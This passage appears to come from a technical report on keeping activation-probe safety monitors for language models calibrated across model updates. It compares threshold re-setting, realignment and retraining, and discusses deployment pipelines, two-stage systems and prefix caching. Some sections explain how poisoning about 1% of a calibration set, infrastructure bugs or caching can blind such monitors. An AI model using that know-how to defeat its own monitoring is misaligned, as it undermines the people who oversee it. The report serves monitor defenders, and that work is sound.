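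For the last column, Schwarz chose a new T on four fifths of the pairs, tested it on the rest and averaged the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless ones flagged. Guessing would give an average error of 50%. A new threshold helps, but it can't separate scores that overlap. The probes' AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on ordinary test data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the matched pairs. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a 1% FPR on the matched harmless prompts would give a TPR of about 6% to 21%.

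Other probes reduce the problem but don't remove it. On three of the models, Schwarz also tested two methods that account for how activations vary together. Their thresholds flagged only one of 479 harmless prompts in the calibration data, but 12.9% to 25.7% of the matched harmless ones. They caught 87.1% to 97.1% of the matched harmful requests. The three alternative classifiers that Schwarz trained on the original data caught only 20.0% to 67.1%, although they flagged at most 21.4% of the harmless requests.

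Language models drafted the matched prompts, and Schwarz was the only person who reviewed and labelled them. An automated judge agreed with 94.2% of the labels but found similar framing in only 72.1% of the pairs. Other developers had also modified two of the five models to refuse less. The percentages therefore show how badly a threshold can do on difficult prompts, but are weak evidence of the FPR on ordinary traffic.

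The effect on an operator depends on how common such prompts are. If they make up 1% of a service's harmless traffic and the monitor flags 90% of them, they add 0.9 percentage points to the FPR, which nearly doubles a 1% FPR. Their share may be lower on a general chatbot and could be far higher on a service for security analysts.

Adding these difficult harmless prompts to the calibration set corrects the measured FPR but can make the monitor miss many harmful prompts. If ten of the added prompts have the ten highest scores in a set of 1,000, they alone determine T, and many harmful prompts will score below it. It is probably better to keep the main set representative of live traffic and measure the FPR on difficult harmless prompts separately. If that rate is unacceptable, the operator needs a better probe.

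### Stored prompts, fresh prompts or live traffic

If a new build leaves the scores unchanged, reusing the stored prompts gives exactly the same threshold T. A fresh sample would still shift T, enough to raise or lower the true FPR by about a third of its target. Stored prompts also make it possible to compare each prompt's score before and after the update.

These prompts can become outdated. If users start to ask about new subjects, re-setting the threshold on the old prompts will still give the right FPR for last year's traffic. According to Shire and Kim, *The base case* matched the old threshold's decisions on harmless inputs and restored the FPR only when those inputs came from the population on which the threshold had been validated. The earlier comparison of WildChat and LMSYS shows how much two collections of ordinary chats can differ. A developer may also have trained the new model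 on prompts from the set, especially if they come from a public dataset, which may make their scores atypical.

Fresh prompts solve both problems, but someone has to confirm that they are harmless. Shire and Kim tested a method called quantile transfer, which avoids this review by using unlabelled live traffic. The operator finds T's rank among the old model's scores on a sample of traffic and sets the new T at the same rank among the new model's scores.

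In the bell-curve example, with the original T of 2.326 and 1% of traffic harmful, the monitor flags 1.74% of all prompts. Harmless prompts that get flagged make up 0.99% of all prompts, and harmful ones make up 0.75%. T therefore falls at about the 17th-highest score among 1,000 prompts, so the operator runs 1,000 prompts on the new build and uses the 17th-highest score as the new T. This allows for harmful prompts in the sample as long as their share stays the same. Under that condition, the FPR in Shire and Kim's nine tests was between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target.

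The method fails when the share of harmful traffic changes. If attacks become more common, the monitor catches a smaller fraction of them. Suppose the scores stay the same but 5% of traffic is harmful when the operator takes the second sample. Harmful prompts now occupy nearly all of the top 17 places, so T rises to 3.41. The FPR falls to 0.03%, and the TPR falls from 75% to 34%.

Shire and Kim measured the same effect on real models. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% between the samples, the FPR fell to 0.12–0.31 times its target. The table compares the TPR before and after re-setting the threshold on stored harmless prompts.

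| Method | TPR across the nine tests |
|---|---|
| Re-set on stored harmless prompts | 35.1% to 72.1% |
| Quantile transfer, harmful share rises from 1% to 5% | 20.5% to 32.0% |
| Quantile transfer, harmful share rises from 1% to 25% | 3.7% to 6.6% |

An operator can avoid this bias by storing one sample of traffic and scoring it on both builds, because the harmful share is then the same for both. But this requires keeping users' prompts, and an operator who is allowed to keep them can have someone remove the harmful ones with little extra effort. Quantile transfer then has few advantages over an ordinary re-set on the remaining harmless prompts.

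### Harmful prompts in the calibration set

Because a handful of top scores determine T, a few harmful prompts in the calibration set, even if included by accident, can raise it enough that the monitor misses many more harmful prompts. In the bell-curve example, if ten of the 1,000 prompts that an operator believes to be harmless were randomly chosen harmful ones, T would rise to 2.67 and the TPR would fall from 75% to 63%. The FPR would also fall, to about 0.4%, so users would not complain and the operator would not learn of the error from them.

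Someone who can write to the stored set can do far more damage. Shire and Kim contaminated 1,000-prompt sets with harmful prompts that the probe scores very highly. With 1% of the set contaminated, T rose above the scores of all the harmless prompts, and the monitor flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts after the re-set in all nine tests. Contaminating 0.5% of the set lowered the TPR by at least ten percentage points in four of the nine tests. Sets of fresh prompts were just as vulnerable as stored ones.

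Re-setting the threshold fails once the contaminated share of the calibration set reaches roughly the target FPR. A larger calibration set therefore doesn't help if the contaminated share stays the same, and with a stricter target, less contamination is enough to make the re-set fail. Quantile transfer tolerated slightly more contamination in the same tests. It still flagged 15.3% to 48.9% of harmful prompts at 1% contamination, but no more than 1.8% at 2%.

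The fourth step of the procedure can expose this kind of failure if the verification prompts are stored separately under different access rights. A disabled monitor flags none of these prompts, so the operator should investigate a count of zero before deploying the new T.

### What a re-set costs

Re-setting the threshold takes little computation for a monitor that reads only prompts, because it needs just one forward pass per prompt and no text generation. For 1,000 prompts of 300 tokens and a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or under a minute on a graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. A monitor of responses needs more computation, because the new model first has to answer every prompt.

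The operator needs to have kept the prompts themselves, because the new build has to be run on them to get new scores. A thousand prompts of this length take up little more than a megabyte, so storing them is a problem only if they contain private data. The operator also needs access to the new model's hidden states at the probe's layer, which isn't available from a provider that returns only text.

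Restoring the FPR needs no new labels if the monitor reads prompts, because a harmless prompt stays harmless on every model. If it reads responses, someone has to confirm that the new model's answers are harmless too, because even a small share of unsafe answers would contaminate the harmless set in the way described above.

Measuring the TPR at the new T requires labelled harmful examples, and detecting a small loss requires many of them. With 100 harmful prompts, a measured TPR near 40% has a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, which is more than the 4.5-point loss after the Mistral update on Aegis. With 2,000 prompts, the standard deviation is 1.1 points. Scoring the same harmful prompts on both builds makes the comparison more precise, because only prompts whose verdict changes contribute to the difference.

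## When a new threshold is not enough: re-standardising, realigning and retraining the probe

A new threshold restores the FPR, but it can't separate harmful and harmless scores that an update has moved closer together. In the bell-curve example, attenuation lowered the mean harmful score from 3 to 2 and the TPR from 75% to 37%. To restore the 75% TPR, the operator would have to lower T from 2.33 to 1.33 and accept an FPR of 9%. Rotating the signal away from the probe's weights causes the same kind of loss.

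To check whether a new threshold is enough, the operator sets T on each build at the highest FPR acceptable for the service and measures the TPR on the same labelled harmful prompts. If the TPR was already low on the old build, the probe was weak before the update. If the update lowered the TPR, the operator can re-standardise the hidden state, realign the new activations with the old model's coordinates, or train a new probe, roughly in order of increasing effort.

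### Re-standardising the hidden state

A linear probe standardises the hidden state using means and standard deviations from the old model. To re-standardise, the operator runs a reference set of prompts through the new build and recomputes them. The weights, the intercept and T stay the same.

Replacing only the means is equivalent to moving the threshold, because it adds the same constant to every score. Only new standard deviations can change the ranking. They help if the update changed the scale of some entries more than others. For example, if the entry that carries most of the signal now varies half as much, dividing by its new standard deviation restores its influence. New standard deviations can't undo a rotation that mixes entries.

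In Shire and Kim's tests on Aegis, replacing only the means gave 76% of the improvement from re-standardising (95% interval 64% to 91%). Replacing the means is equivalent to changing the threshold, so a new threshold could have achieved most of the improvement. In the pruning submission they cite, replacing only the means reversed most of the fall in TPR at the fixed threshold, which a new threshold could also have done.

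The FPR depends heavily on the mix of prompts in the reference set. With the probe's own training prompts, half of them harmful, the FPR was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. With 1,000 prompts of simulated live traffic, 1% of them harmful, it was 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on Aegis and 22 to 24 times on WildGuardMix. A purely harmless reference set gave similar results. In eight of the nine tests, the simulated-traffic and harmless sets both did worse than leaving the monitor unchanged.

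To see why, suppose harmless prompts average 1.0 on some entry and harmful prompts average 2.0. The training set was half harmful, so the stored mean is 1.5, and a typical harmless prompt is 0.5 below it. If the operator recomputes the mean from harmless prompts, it becomes 1.0, and the same prompt is now average. The prompt has moved towards the harmful side, although neither it nor the model has changed. Added up over all entries, these shifts raise every score by half the distance between the two classes' mean scores. In the bell-curve example, the rise is 1.5, which increases the FPR from 1% to 20%.

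The same calculation roughly fits the measurements. An AUROC of 0.92, typical of the Aegis probes, corresponds to a distance of about two standard deviations and a predicted FPR of about 9%. For WildGuardMix, where the AUROC is about 0.97, the predicted FPR is about 16%. The measured values for WildGuardMix are higher, perhaps because a reference set with few harmful prompts also has smaller standard deviations, and dividing by them stretches the scores.

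A reference set with a larger share of harmful prompts than the training set is more dangerous than one with a smaller share, because it lowers every score and the monitor flags fewer prompts, including harmful ones.

Resetting the threshold T after re-standardising removes any such constant error. But if only the FPR has changed, a new threshold is enough, so re-standardising is unnecessary.

Corrections based on means and standard deviations can also fail when the monitor isn't a linear probe. Shire and Kim tried one on a monitor that scores prompts by similarity, keeping T the same number of standard deviations above the mean. On Qwen2.5, the TPR fell to 0.3% or less at layers 4 to 26. On Mistral, the FPR was 3 to 55 times its target.

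### Realigning the activations

Realignment uses unlabelled prompts to learn how the new model's activations correspond to the old model's:

1. Run the same prompts through both models and store the hidden states at the probe's layer.
2. Subtract each model's mean. Call the results $x_i$ for the new model and $y_i$ for the old one.
3. Find a matrix $A$ that turns each $x_i$ into something close to $y_i$.
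4. Apply $A$ to each live prompt's centred hidden state, add the old model's mean and score the result with the old probe.

The two usual ways to find $A$ differ in what they allow it to do. A ridge map can rotate, stretch and shrink, with a penalty $\lambda$ that keeps its entries small:

$$\min_A \sum_i \lVert y_i - A x_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_F^2$$

A Procrustes map has no penalty, but $A$ can only rotate or reflect. The map therefore preserves lengths, so it can undo a rotation but not a change of scale.

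Once fitted, the map adds no computation to running a linear probe. The realigned score is still a weighted sum of the new model's activations, so the operator can combine $A$ with the old weights into one new set of weights.

For the ridge map, these new weights are exactly those of a ridge regression with the same $\lambda$ that predicts the old scores from the new activations. An operator who has kept the prompts and their old scores can therefore fit the realigned probe directly, even if the old model is no longer available. The method is limited because it fits the realigned probe to all the old scores, including the mistaken ones.

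### Why two studies reach different verdicts on realignment

Duan recommends realignment as the default repair after fine-tuning. The recommendation is based on five options, ordered from least to most effort: do nothing, realign, recalibrate the scores, train a small classifier on a few labels, or retrain fully. Duan assigned each damaged probe the first option that recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70.

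Of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Probes for personal data accounted for 51 of the repairs. Their AUROC was 0.855 before the update and fell by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Probes for harmful requests accounted for another 27 and recovered to an AUROC of at least 0.954, slightly above their original 0.951. The probes got much worse when Duan used a random rotation or paired the prompts incorrectly, so the benefit came from matching the right activations.

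The success rule is lenient, because a probe whose AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71, though the actual recoveries were far better. More importantly, the rule uses only AUROC. Duan concludes that no probe needed its scores recalibrated, but ordinary recalibration preserves the order of the scores and so can't change AUROC. It could therefore never have counted as a necessary repair under this rule.

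Shire and Kim tested the FPR instead. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the map, so they tried both kinds, using 1,000 stored harmless prompts. They kept the old probe and T. The table shows how many updates had an FPR off target by more than a factor of 1.5 after realignment.

| Updates | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|
| First phase (from base models) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase (later releases and post-training steps) | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
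| LoRA fine-tuning | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

In every case, AUROC stayed above the cut-offs for both a big drop and an operational failure, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A realigned probe can rank prompts well and still have the wrong FPR. Suppose realignment multiplies every score in the bell-curve example by 0.9. AUROC stays at 0.983, but at the old T the FPR falls to 0.49% and the TPR to 66%. Lowering T to 2.09 restores both rates.

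Ridge regression tends to produce this kind of shrinkage, because its predictions vary less than the values they predict. That may be why the ridge map did worse, but it isn't established. In an earlier run, Shire and Kim had predicted how much each map would change the spread of the scores, and that prediction failed.

The studies also started from different conditions, since Duan repaired probes that had lost AUROC, while Shire and Kim's probes still ranked prompts well. Before any repair in Shire and Kim's second phase, the FPR had changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in only three of the nine updates. The ridge map left the FPR off target in all nine, so it made some working thresholds worse. An operator should therefore realign only if the ranking has deteriorated, and always re-set T afterwards.

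### How many prompts realignment needs

The new T should be set on different prompts from those used to fit the map. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 entries per hidden state, a ridge map with a small penalty can reproduce the old scores on the fitting prompts almost exactly. The old T would then appear correct on those prompts but still be wrong for new ones.

A larger set of prompts should also improve the map itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses ridge maps to transfer probes between different language models. For Qwen-14B, whose hidden states have 5,120 entries, increasing the number of activation pairs from about 5,000 to 76,000 raised the average AUROC from 0.763 to 0.873. The larger set contained about 21,000 different texts, or four per entry. Shire and Kim had about one prompt for every four entries, which may have contributed to their poor results. Two versions of one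 model should need fewer prompts than two different models because their activations are more alike, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

The kind of prompt used to fit the map may matter too. In a separate test on seven Aegis updates, Shire and Kim fitted a ridge map on the probe's training prompts and 1,000 further harmful ones. They expected this to leave the FPR further from its target than no repair would in at least four of the seven, but could not show this for any. Whether ridge or Procrustes came closer to the target depended on the probe. Procrustes came closer in two of the seven updates with the selected penalty on large weights, and in six with a weaker one. An operator who realigns a probe should probably compare both maps on held-out prompts.

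Contamination is less of a problem for realignment than for re-setting T, because the map depends on all the prompts while T depends on the few highest scores. Shire and Kim replaced up to 1% of the harmless prompts with harmful ones that the probe scores very highly. The FPR after realignment changed by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases. If an operator re-sets T after realigning, however, contamination of the prompts used to re-set it can still affect T.

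### Where realignment falls short of retraining

*Fighting the drift* reaches a less optimistic conclusion than Duan about label-free repair. Shire and Kim report that this submission uses both AUROC and the TPR at a 1% FPR, and that realignment closes much of the gap between the old probe and a newly trained one. However, performance after realignment can level off below that of the newly trained probe, and is sometimes worse than that of the old probe with no repair.

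The size of the update could explain the difference from Duan's results. Duan used LoRA adapters, which change the weights in a restricted way, so a single matrix may describe their effect on the activations well. Full post-training can change the model in ways that no single matrix can reverse.

A realigned probe also can't take full advantage of a model whose activations separate the classes better than before, because realignment is meant to reproduce the old scores. Such improvements seem to be common. When Shire and Kim trained new probes after base-to-instruct updates, the median AUROC across layers rose in all eight comparisons, typically by about 0.006. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes that detect truth in OLMo-3, with lower probe error on the post-trained versions than on the base model at every number of training labels.

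### Retraining the probe

To retrain, the operator runs labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the new model, fits a probe at each candidate layer and chooses the one that works best on held-out prompts. The old threshold T does not apply to the new probe, so the operator sets a new one using harmless prompts that were not in the probe's training data.

In Duan's experiments, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC across 42 cells. This suggests fine-tuning usually moved the signal rather than erasing it. Das and Fioretto likewise advise retraining probes after fine-tuning.

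Retraining a monitor of prompts often takes less work than its place at the end of Duan's ladder suggests. The labels from the original training set still apply. Running 4,000 prompts of 300 tokens through a model with 7 billion parameters takes about three minutes on the graphics processor assumed earlier, and one pass gives the activations at every layer. Retraining takes more work for monitors of responses, which need labels for the new model's answers, and for probes whose training data the operator has deleted or never had.

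With very few labels, realigning a probe can work better than retraining it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* compared ridge-mapped probes with probes trained from scratch on up to 500 labels. Without any labels from the new model, the mapped probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, often matching or beating probes trained from scratch on 500 labels. Adjusting a mapped probe with 25 labels usually didn't improve it further. These comparisons also use AUROC, so they don't show which probe would catch more at a 1% FPR.

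### Which probes need retraining most

A probe that uses only the prompt's last token is more likely to need retraining than one that uses the tokens of the text itself. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes on base models and tested them on the post-trained versions, and vice versa, measuring the loss in $d'$, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. On tokens within the text, the loss was at most 0.54 at any depth. At the prompt's last token, just before the model answers, the loss generally grew with depth, but newly trained probes could still extract the information there.

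Even a loss of 0.54 matters at a strict FPR. In the bell-curve example, it would reduce $d'$ from 3 to 2.46 and the TPR from 75% to 55%. *Represented but misread* includes datasets for studying authorship, so the losses may differ for harmful requests. Still, the result fits the earlier comparison, in which Duan's last-token probes lost more AUROC than Shire and Kim's averaged ones. An operator who is retraining anyway could also try averaging or an earlier layer, which may reduce the loss from the next update.

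Post-training can also rotate a probe's direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied probes that detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The probe's direction after post-training had a cosine similarity with the base model's direction of 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter version. By the cosine rule, these rotations would lower the TPR in the bell-curve example to 43% and 57% respectively, although Tsatsos's results show that the rule can be very inaccurate for a real probe.

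The similarity between the supervised stage and the later ones was at least 0.998. A probe trained after the supervised stage may therefore remain usable through the rest of post-training, as long as the operator checks T at each step.

### Choosing between the repairs

To compare several possible repairs, the operator can set a separate T for each one to give the same target FPR, then measure the TPR on the same held-out harmful prompts. The table assumes a linear probe that monitors prompts.

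| Repair | Labels | Computation | What it restores | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New T | confirmed harmless prompts | one pass of about 1,000 prompts | the FPR | the TPR stays low if the signal is attenuated or rotated |
| Re-standardising | harmful and harmless prompts in the original proportions; old labels are enough | one pass of the training prompts | most of the FPR error, and the influence of entries whose scale has changed | a different share of harmful prompts shifts every score |
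| Realigning | none for the map; confirmed harmless prompts for the new T | one pass of probably several thousand prompts, plus fitting the map | the ranking, often close to its old quality | the FPR is wrong until the operator re-sets T |
| Retraining | hundreds to thousands of both classes; old labels are enough | one pass of all labelled prompts, plus fitting a probe at each layer | the ranking, including any improvement in the new model | the labels may not cover the harm in live traffic, and T must be set again |

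## Keeping thresholds valid in a deployment pipeline

An operator with several models and monitors has to repeat these checks and repairs at every change, so it makes sense to make them part of the release process. Shire and Kim tested the two central steps, counting flags on stored harmless prompts and re-setting T, on real updates. Nobody seems to have tested a complete routine over a series of releases, so much of what follows is engineering judgement.

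### A record for each threshold

Each threshold needs a record of the conditions under which it is valid. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Monitor and target | harmful requests, 1% FPR |
| Threshold and date | 2.31, 14 September 2026 |
| Probe | hash of the weights, intercept, means and standard deviations |
| Model | hashes of the weights and the configuration file |
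| Precision | INT4, AWQ |
| Chat template | hash, including the default system prompt |
| Layer and pooling | layer 16, average over the user's message |
| Serving software | engine version, processor type, prefix caching off |
| Harmless prompts | set 7, 50 of 5,000 flagged |
| Harmful prompts | set 3, 371 of 500 flagged |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes whenever they do. It identifies a file more reliably than a name, because a developer can replace a file without renaming it. The configuration file needs its own hash because a new release can also change settings such as the position encoding or the vocabulary size, as happened in seven of the 18 pairs of checkpoints that Shire and Kim list.

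When a build starts, the serving software can compare it with the record and reject T if anything differs. This would stop an operator from accidentally using an old threshold with a new build.

### Which changes call for a check

| Event | What to run | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including a short fine-tune | full check | strong: T failed in 11 of 18 tests |
| New precision or quantization method | full check | none on the FPR at a frozen T |
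| New chat template or system prompt | full check | indirect: tested only together with new weights |
| New layer, pooling rule or probe | new threshold | follows from how the score is computed |
| New serving software or cache setting | full check, and a comparison of activations | one unreviewed project |
| New processor type or batch size | count on harmless prompts | small effects on prompt monitors |
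| New users or uses of the service | count on fresh harmless prompts | strong: the FPR differs between prompt collections |

A full check means running both the stored harmless prompts and the labelled harmful ones. Running one on a fixed schedule is also sensible, in case someone changes a build without telling the monitoring team.

### From check to release

Before a new build goes live, the pipeline can work through four steps:

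1. Check: run both sets of prompts through the new build and count the flags at the old T.
2. Re-set: compute a new T from the same harmless scores and verify it on separate harmless prompts.
3. Repair: if the TPR at the new T is below the monitor's minimum, realign or retrain the probe, then set T again.
4. Block: if the repaired monitor is still below its minimum, hold the release or add another safeguard, such as a text classifier that checks every exchange.

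Suppose the build in the record gets new weights, and at the old T the monitor now flags 120 of the 5,000 harmless prompts and 410 of the 500 harmful ones. The FPR has risen from 1% to 2.4%. The new T brings the FPR back to 1%, with 50 harmless prompts flagged. The monitor now flags 352 harmful prompts, so the TPR is 70.4%, down from 74.2% before the weights changed. If the operator requires at least 70%, the build passes. But a TPR measured on 500 prompts has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so a person should review a result this close to the minimum.

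The evidence for the repairs in step 3 mostly concerns AUROC. No study gives a minimum TPR or a rule for when to block a release. These choices depend on how much harm a missed request can do and on the other safeguards.

The pipeline could re-set T for every build, even if the count has hardly changed, because the check has already produced the scores. But automatic re-sets can hide a large change or base T on a contaminated calibration set. A reasonable compromise is to log the count at the old T every time and ask a person to approve any re-set where the FPR has at least doubled or halved.

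### A trial run beside the old build

A trial run, often called a shadow deployment, can test parts of the live system that stored prompts miss. The new build receives copies of live requests while users still get the old build's answers. The operator can compare the two monitors' decisions on the same requests under real batch sizes, templates and caching.

Anthropic ran its current design in shadow mode on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 before relying on it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They report the share of traffic flagged but do not compare it with results from a monitor on an older model, so the run is a precedent for shadow testing but does not show whether a threshold carries over.

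They also found during development and attack testing that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end. For example, a probe might read the wrong layer after an upgrade. An operator can check for such bugs by sending a few known harmful prompts through the whole live system, including the step that blocks the answer.

### Alerts on live traffic

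After release, the live flag rate depends partly on how many prompts are harmful. If their share is $\pi$,

$$\text{flag rate} = (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR} + \pi\,\text{TPR}$$

A change in the model and a change in use can cancel out in the share of prompts flagged. In the bell-curve example with 0.1% harmful traffic, the monitor flags 1.07% of prompts. Suppose an update lowers all scores by half a standard deviation, and in the same week the harmful share rises to 1.5%. The monitor now flags 1.09%, which looks normal, but it misses 43% of harmful prompts instead of 25%.

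The target FPR is also a poor baseline for an alert, because live prompts differ from calibration prompts. *Beyond AUROC* set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 curated harmless prompts and then applied them to messages from real users. The FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, and for one detector it ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%. With so few calibration prompts, chance alone could produce an FPR of up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too. Anthropic saw the opposite with one of its text classifiers, which was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat but refused only 0.038% of production queries. An operator should therefore take the baseline from the first weeks of live traffic.

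To separate the two causes, the operator can run the stored harmless prompts through the live build every day.

| Live flag rate | FPR on stored prompts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| changed | unchanged | users or attackers are behaving differently |
| changed | changed | the build or the serving software has changed |
| unchanged | changed | the build has changed, and a change in use hides it |

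Alerts should cover falls as well as rises. The daily comparison itself is engineering judgement.

### What the routine costs

Suppose a service runs three checkpoints, each at four precisions, which makes 12 builds. Each build has six monitors, for example for weapons, malware and personal data, so the service needs 72 thresholds. The operator runs 5,000 harmless prompts per build. One forward pass produces the hidden states at every layer, so all six monitors can share it:

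$$12 \times 5{,}000 = 60{,}000 \text{ forward passes}$$

If each monitor ran its own passes, the total would be 360,000. With 300-token prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model and the GPU assumed earlier, the 60,000 passes take about 42 minutes, plus the time to load each build. A new checkpoint adds four builds and 24 thresholds, which takes 20,000 passes, or about 14 minutes. Adding 500 harmful prompts for each monitor takes another 36,000 passes across all 12 builds, or about 25 minutes.

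Labelling new data for every build would take far more work. With 4,000 labelled examples per monitor, the number Shire and Kim used to train each probe, six monitors on each of 12 builds would need 288,000 labels. At 30 seconds each, that is 2,400 hours.

This comparison is fair only for monitors of responses, because labels on prompts stay valid on every build. For six prompt monitors, the operator would need 24,000 labels once, which would take about 200 hours. For response monitors, resetting the thresholds itself adds 500 hours at the same speed, because the operator has to confirm that the 60,000 new answers are harmless. Many operators would probably have a larger model do most of this work and review only a sample themselves.

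If each of the 72 threshold checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a full round produces about 0.7 false alarms on average. This is another reason to have a person look at the numbers before the pipeline blocks a release.

### What Google and Anthropic have published

Kramár and colleagues monitor prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyber-attacks. They choose one threshold using only short validation prompts, then test it on long prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Whether the threshold carries over depends on the probe's design. One design flagged 1.1% of ordinary coding prompts, but 82.1% when code repositories were added. The design they selected flagged 0.7% and 1.2%. Training on long prompts is an alternative, but it cost 22 times as much.

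A threshold can fail because of input length even if the model doesn't change. An operator whose service accepts long documents should count flags on long harmless prompts separately.

The main text doesn't describe what Google does with a probe or its threshold when it updates Gemini. Anthropic's account has the same gap. Cunningham and colleagues compared probe designs on Claude Sonnet 4, then used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the production system. They don't explain how they moved from one model to the other, whether they reused any part of the old probe, or how they would handle a change of precision. For the comparison, they cut conversations to 20,000 tokens and give no separate results for longer ones.

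Both companies may have procedures that they haven't published. But an operator can't currently copy a tested procedure from either.

### Two-stage systems have more than one threshold

Both companies describe systems in which a probe screens all traffic and a larger classifier checks part of it. In the version by Kramár and colleagues, the probe passes prompts that score at or below a lower threshold, flags those at or above an upper one, and sends those in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

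An update that shifts the scores moves different prompts into this band. The table uses the bell-curve example with thresholds of 1.645 and 3.5.

| Shift of all scores | Harmless prompts sent to the larger model | Harmless prompts flagged by the probe alone | Harmful prompts passed by the probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0.02% | 8.8% |
| Up by 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.13% | 3.2% |
| Down by 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.003% | 19.6% |

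After the upward shift, the larger model checks two and a half times as many harmless prompts. This noticeably raises the operator's bill, since the larger model accounts for nearly all the cost of such a system. The downward shift saves money but more than doubles the share of harmful prompts that never reach the larger model. The final refusal rate may hardly change in either case, because the larger model clears most of the harmless prompts. Operators should therefore track the share of traffic sent to the larger model as well as the share refused.

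Anthropic's system has a single probe threshold for sending an exchange on. In the shadow deployment, the probe sent on about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so about one in 110 of these exchanges ended in a refusal. For exchanges that reach the second stage, Cunningham and colleagues combine both scores before the sigmoid:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

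If an update raises every probe score by $c$, the final score rises by $0.55c$. The final decision therefore still depends on the guarded model's activations, even though the larger classifier reads text and doesn't use them. The operator has to check both the threshold for sending exchanges to the larger classifier and the threshold for refusing them.

### Keeping one threshold across releases

The method for security detectors mentioned earlier, which recalibrates the whole score scale, is especially useful for a probe with several thresholds. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives the steps for each release:

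1. Score $n$ harmless inputs with the new detector and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Assign an FPR of $(k - 0.3175)/(n + 0.365)$ to the $k$-th highest score. This is approximately the median FPR that a threshold at that rank would have on new inputs.
3. Fit a monotone curve through these pairs, so that every score has an estimated FPR.
4. Convert the FPR to a fixed scale on which 0.1 always means 10%, 0.3 means 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%.

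The developer ships the resulting conversion, a file of under 200 KB, with the detector. Users who want a 1% FPR set their threshold to 0.3 in every release. In the bell-curve example, the raw threshold for a 1% FPR is 0.911 after the sigmoid. If an update raises all scores by 0.5 before the sigmoid, the raw threshold becomes 0.944. Each release's file converts that release's raw threshold to 0.3, so users can keep the same setting. A service can also block exchanges at 0.5 and send them to a second stage at 0.1, and both settings keep the same FPR across releases.

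Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud, using 59,706 legitimate transactions for calibration and 139,315 others for testing. The FPR was 1.02% for a 1% target and 0.1005% for a 0.1% target. The reported 0.0093% for a 0.01% target is harder to trust, because Berlin also says that 24 calibration transactions tie for the highest score, which would rule out any calibration FPR between zero and 0.04%.

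The test used one detector and one split of the data, and it did not involve a language model. It shows that the calibration works, but not that it holds over successive releases. For a probe, the method should work as well as resetting a single threshold T, since it uses the same scores from harmless prompts, but it needs more of them at strict FPR targets. By Berlin's planning rule, 5,000 prompts determine a 1% FPR to within about 28% of its value, but a 0.1% FPR only to within about 89%. The fixed scale also hides any loss of detection, so Berlin compares the TPR separately before each release.

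### What prefix caching hides from a probe

The serving software can change a monitor's input without changing the model. Many requests start with the same text, such as a long system prompt or the earlier turns of a conversation, so the software keeps the attention data for text it has processed and reuses it. According to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), vLLM, a widely used serving engine, stores this data in blocks of 16 tokens by default and reuses every block that matches the start of a new request.

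The engine doesn't recompute hidden states for reused tokens, so a probe gets no activations from them. It always computes at least the last prompt token, because it needs that token to predict the next one. *ProbeX*, the unreviewed code project mentioned earlier, found that probes on the last token were unaffected. Monitors that use earlier tokens were 94.4% blind on requests with shared beginnings, apparently meaning that they got no activations for that share of tokens. Forcing the engine to recompute everything fixed this but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

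Prompt caching can invalidate a threshold if the monitor scores only uncached tokens. Suppose a monitor averages over a 300-token prompt, of which 240 tokens are a shared system prompt. If the operator sets the threshold T with caching off, the score reflects all 300 tokens, but in live use with caching on it reflects only 60, so T no longer fits. Averaging over the user's message alone avoids this for the first message, but in later turns the earlier messages are cached too. The calibration run has the same problem if caching is on, because all 5,000 prompts share the template's opening text.

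Instead of recomputing, the engine could store one score per token for each monitor alongside the cached block, which may take less compute. It would discard a monitor's scores when its probe changes. In an ordinary language model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a linear probe's score for a cached token is the same each time. This follows from the arithmetic, but *ProbeX* doesn't report a test of it.

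The usual method of reading activations can also slow generation, because it prevents the engine from replaying pre-recorded sequences of processor operations. In *ProbeX*, this method increased the time per generated token by 194% in vLLM and 76% in SGLang, another serving engine, with one request at a time. A custom operation inside the recorded sequence added almost no time. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), an open-source plug-in, captures the internal states that an operator names in a configuration file. That file belongs in the threshold record, because a wrong entry would give the probe the wrong input.

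### Monitoring every token

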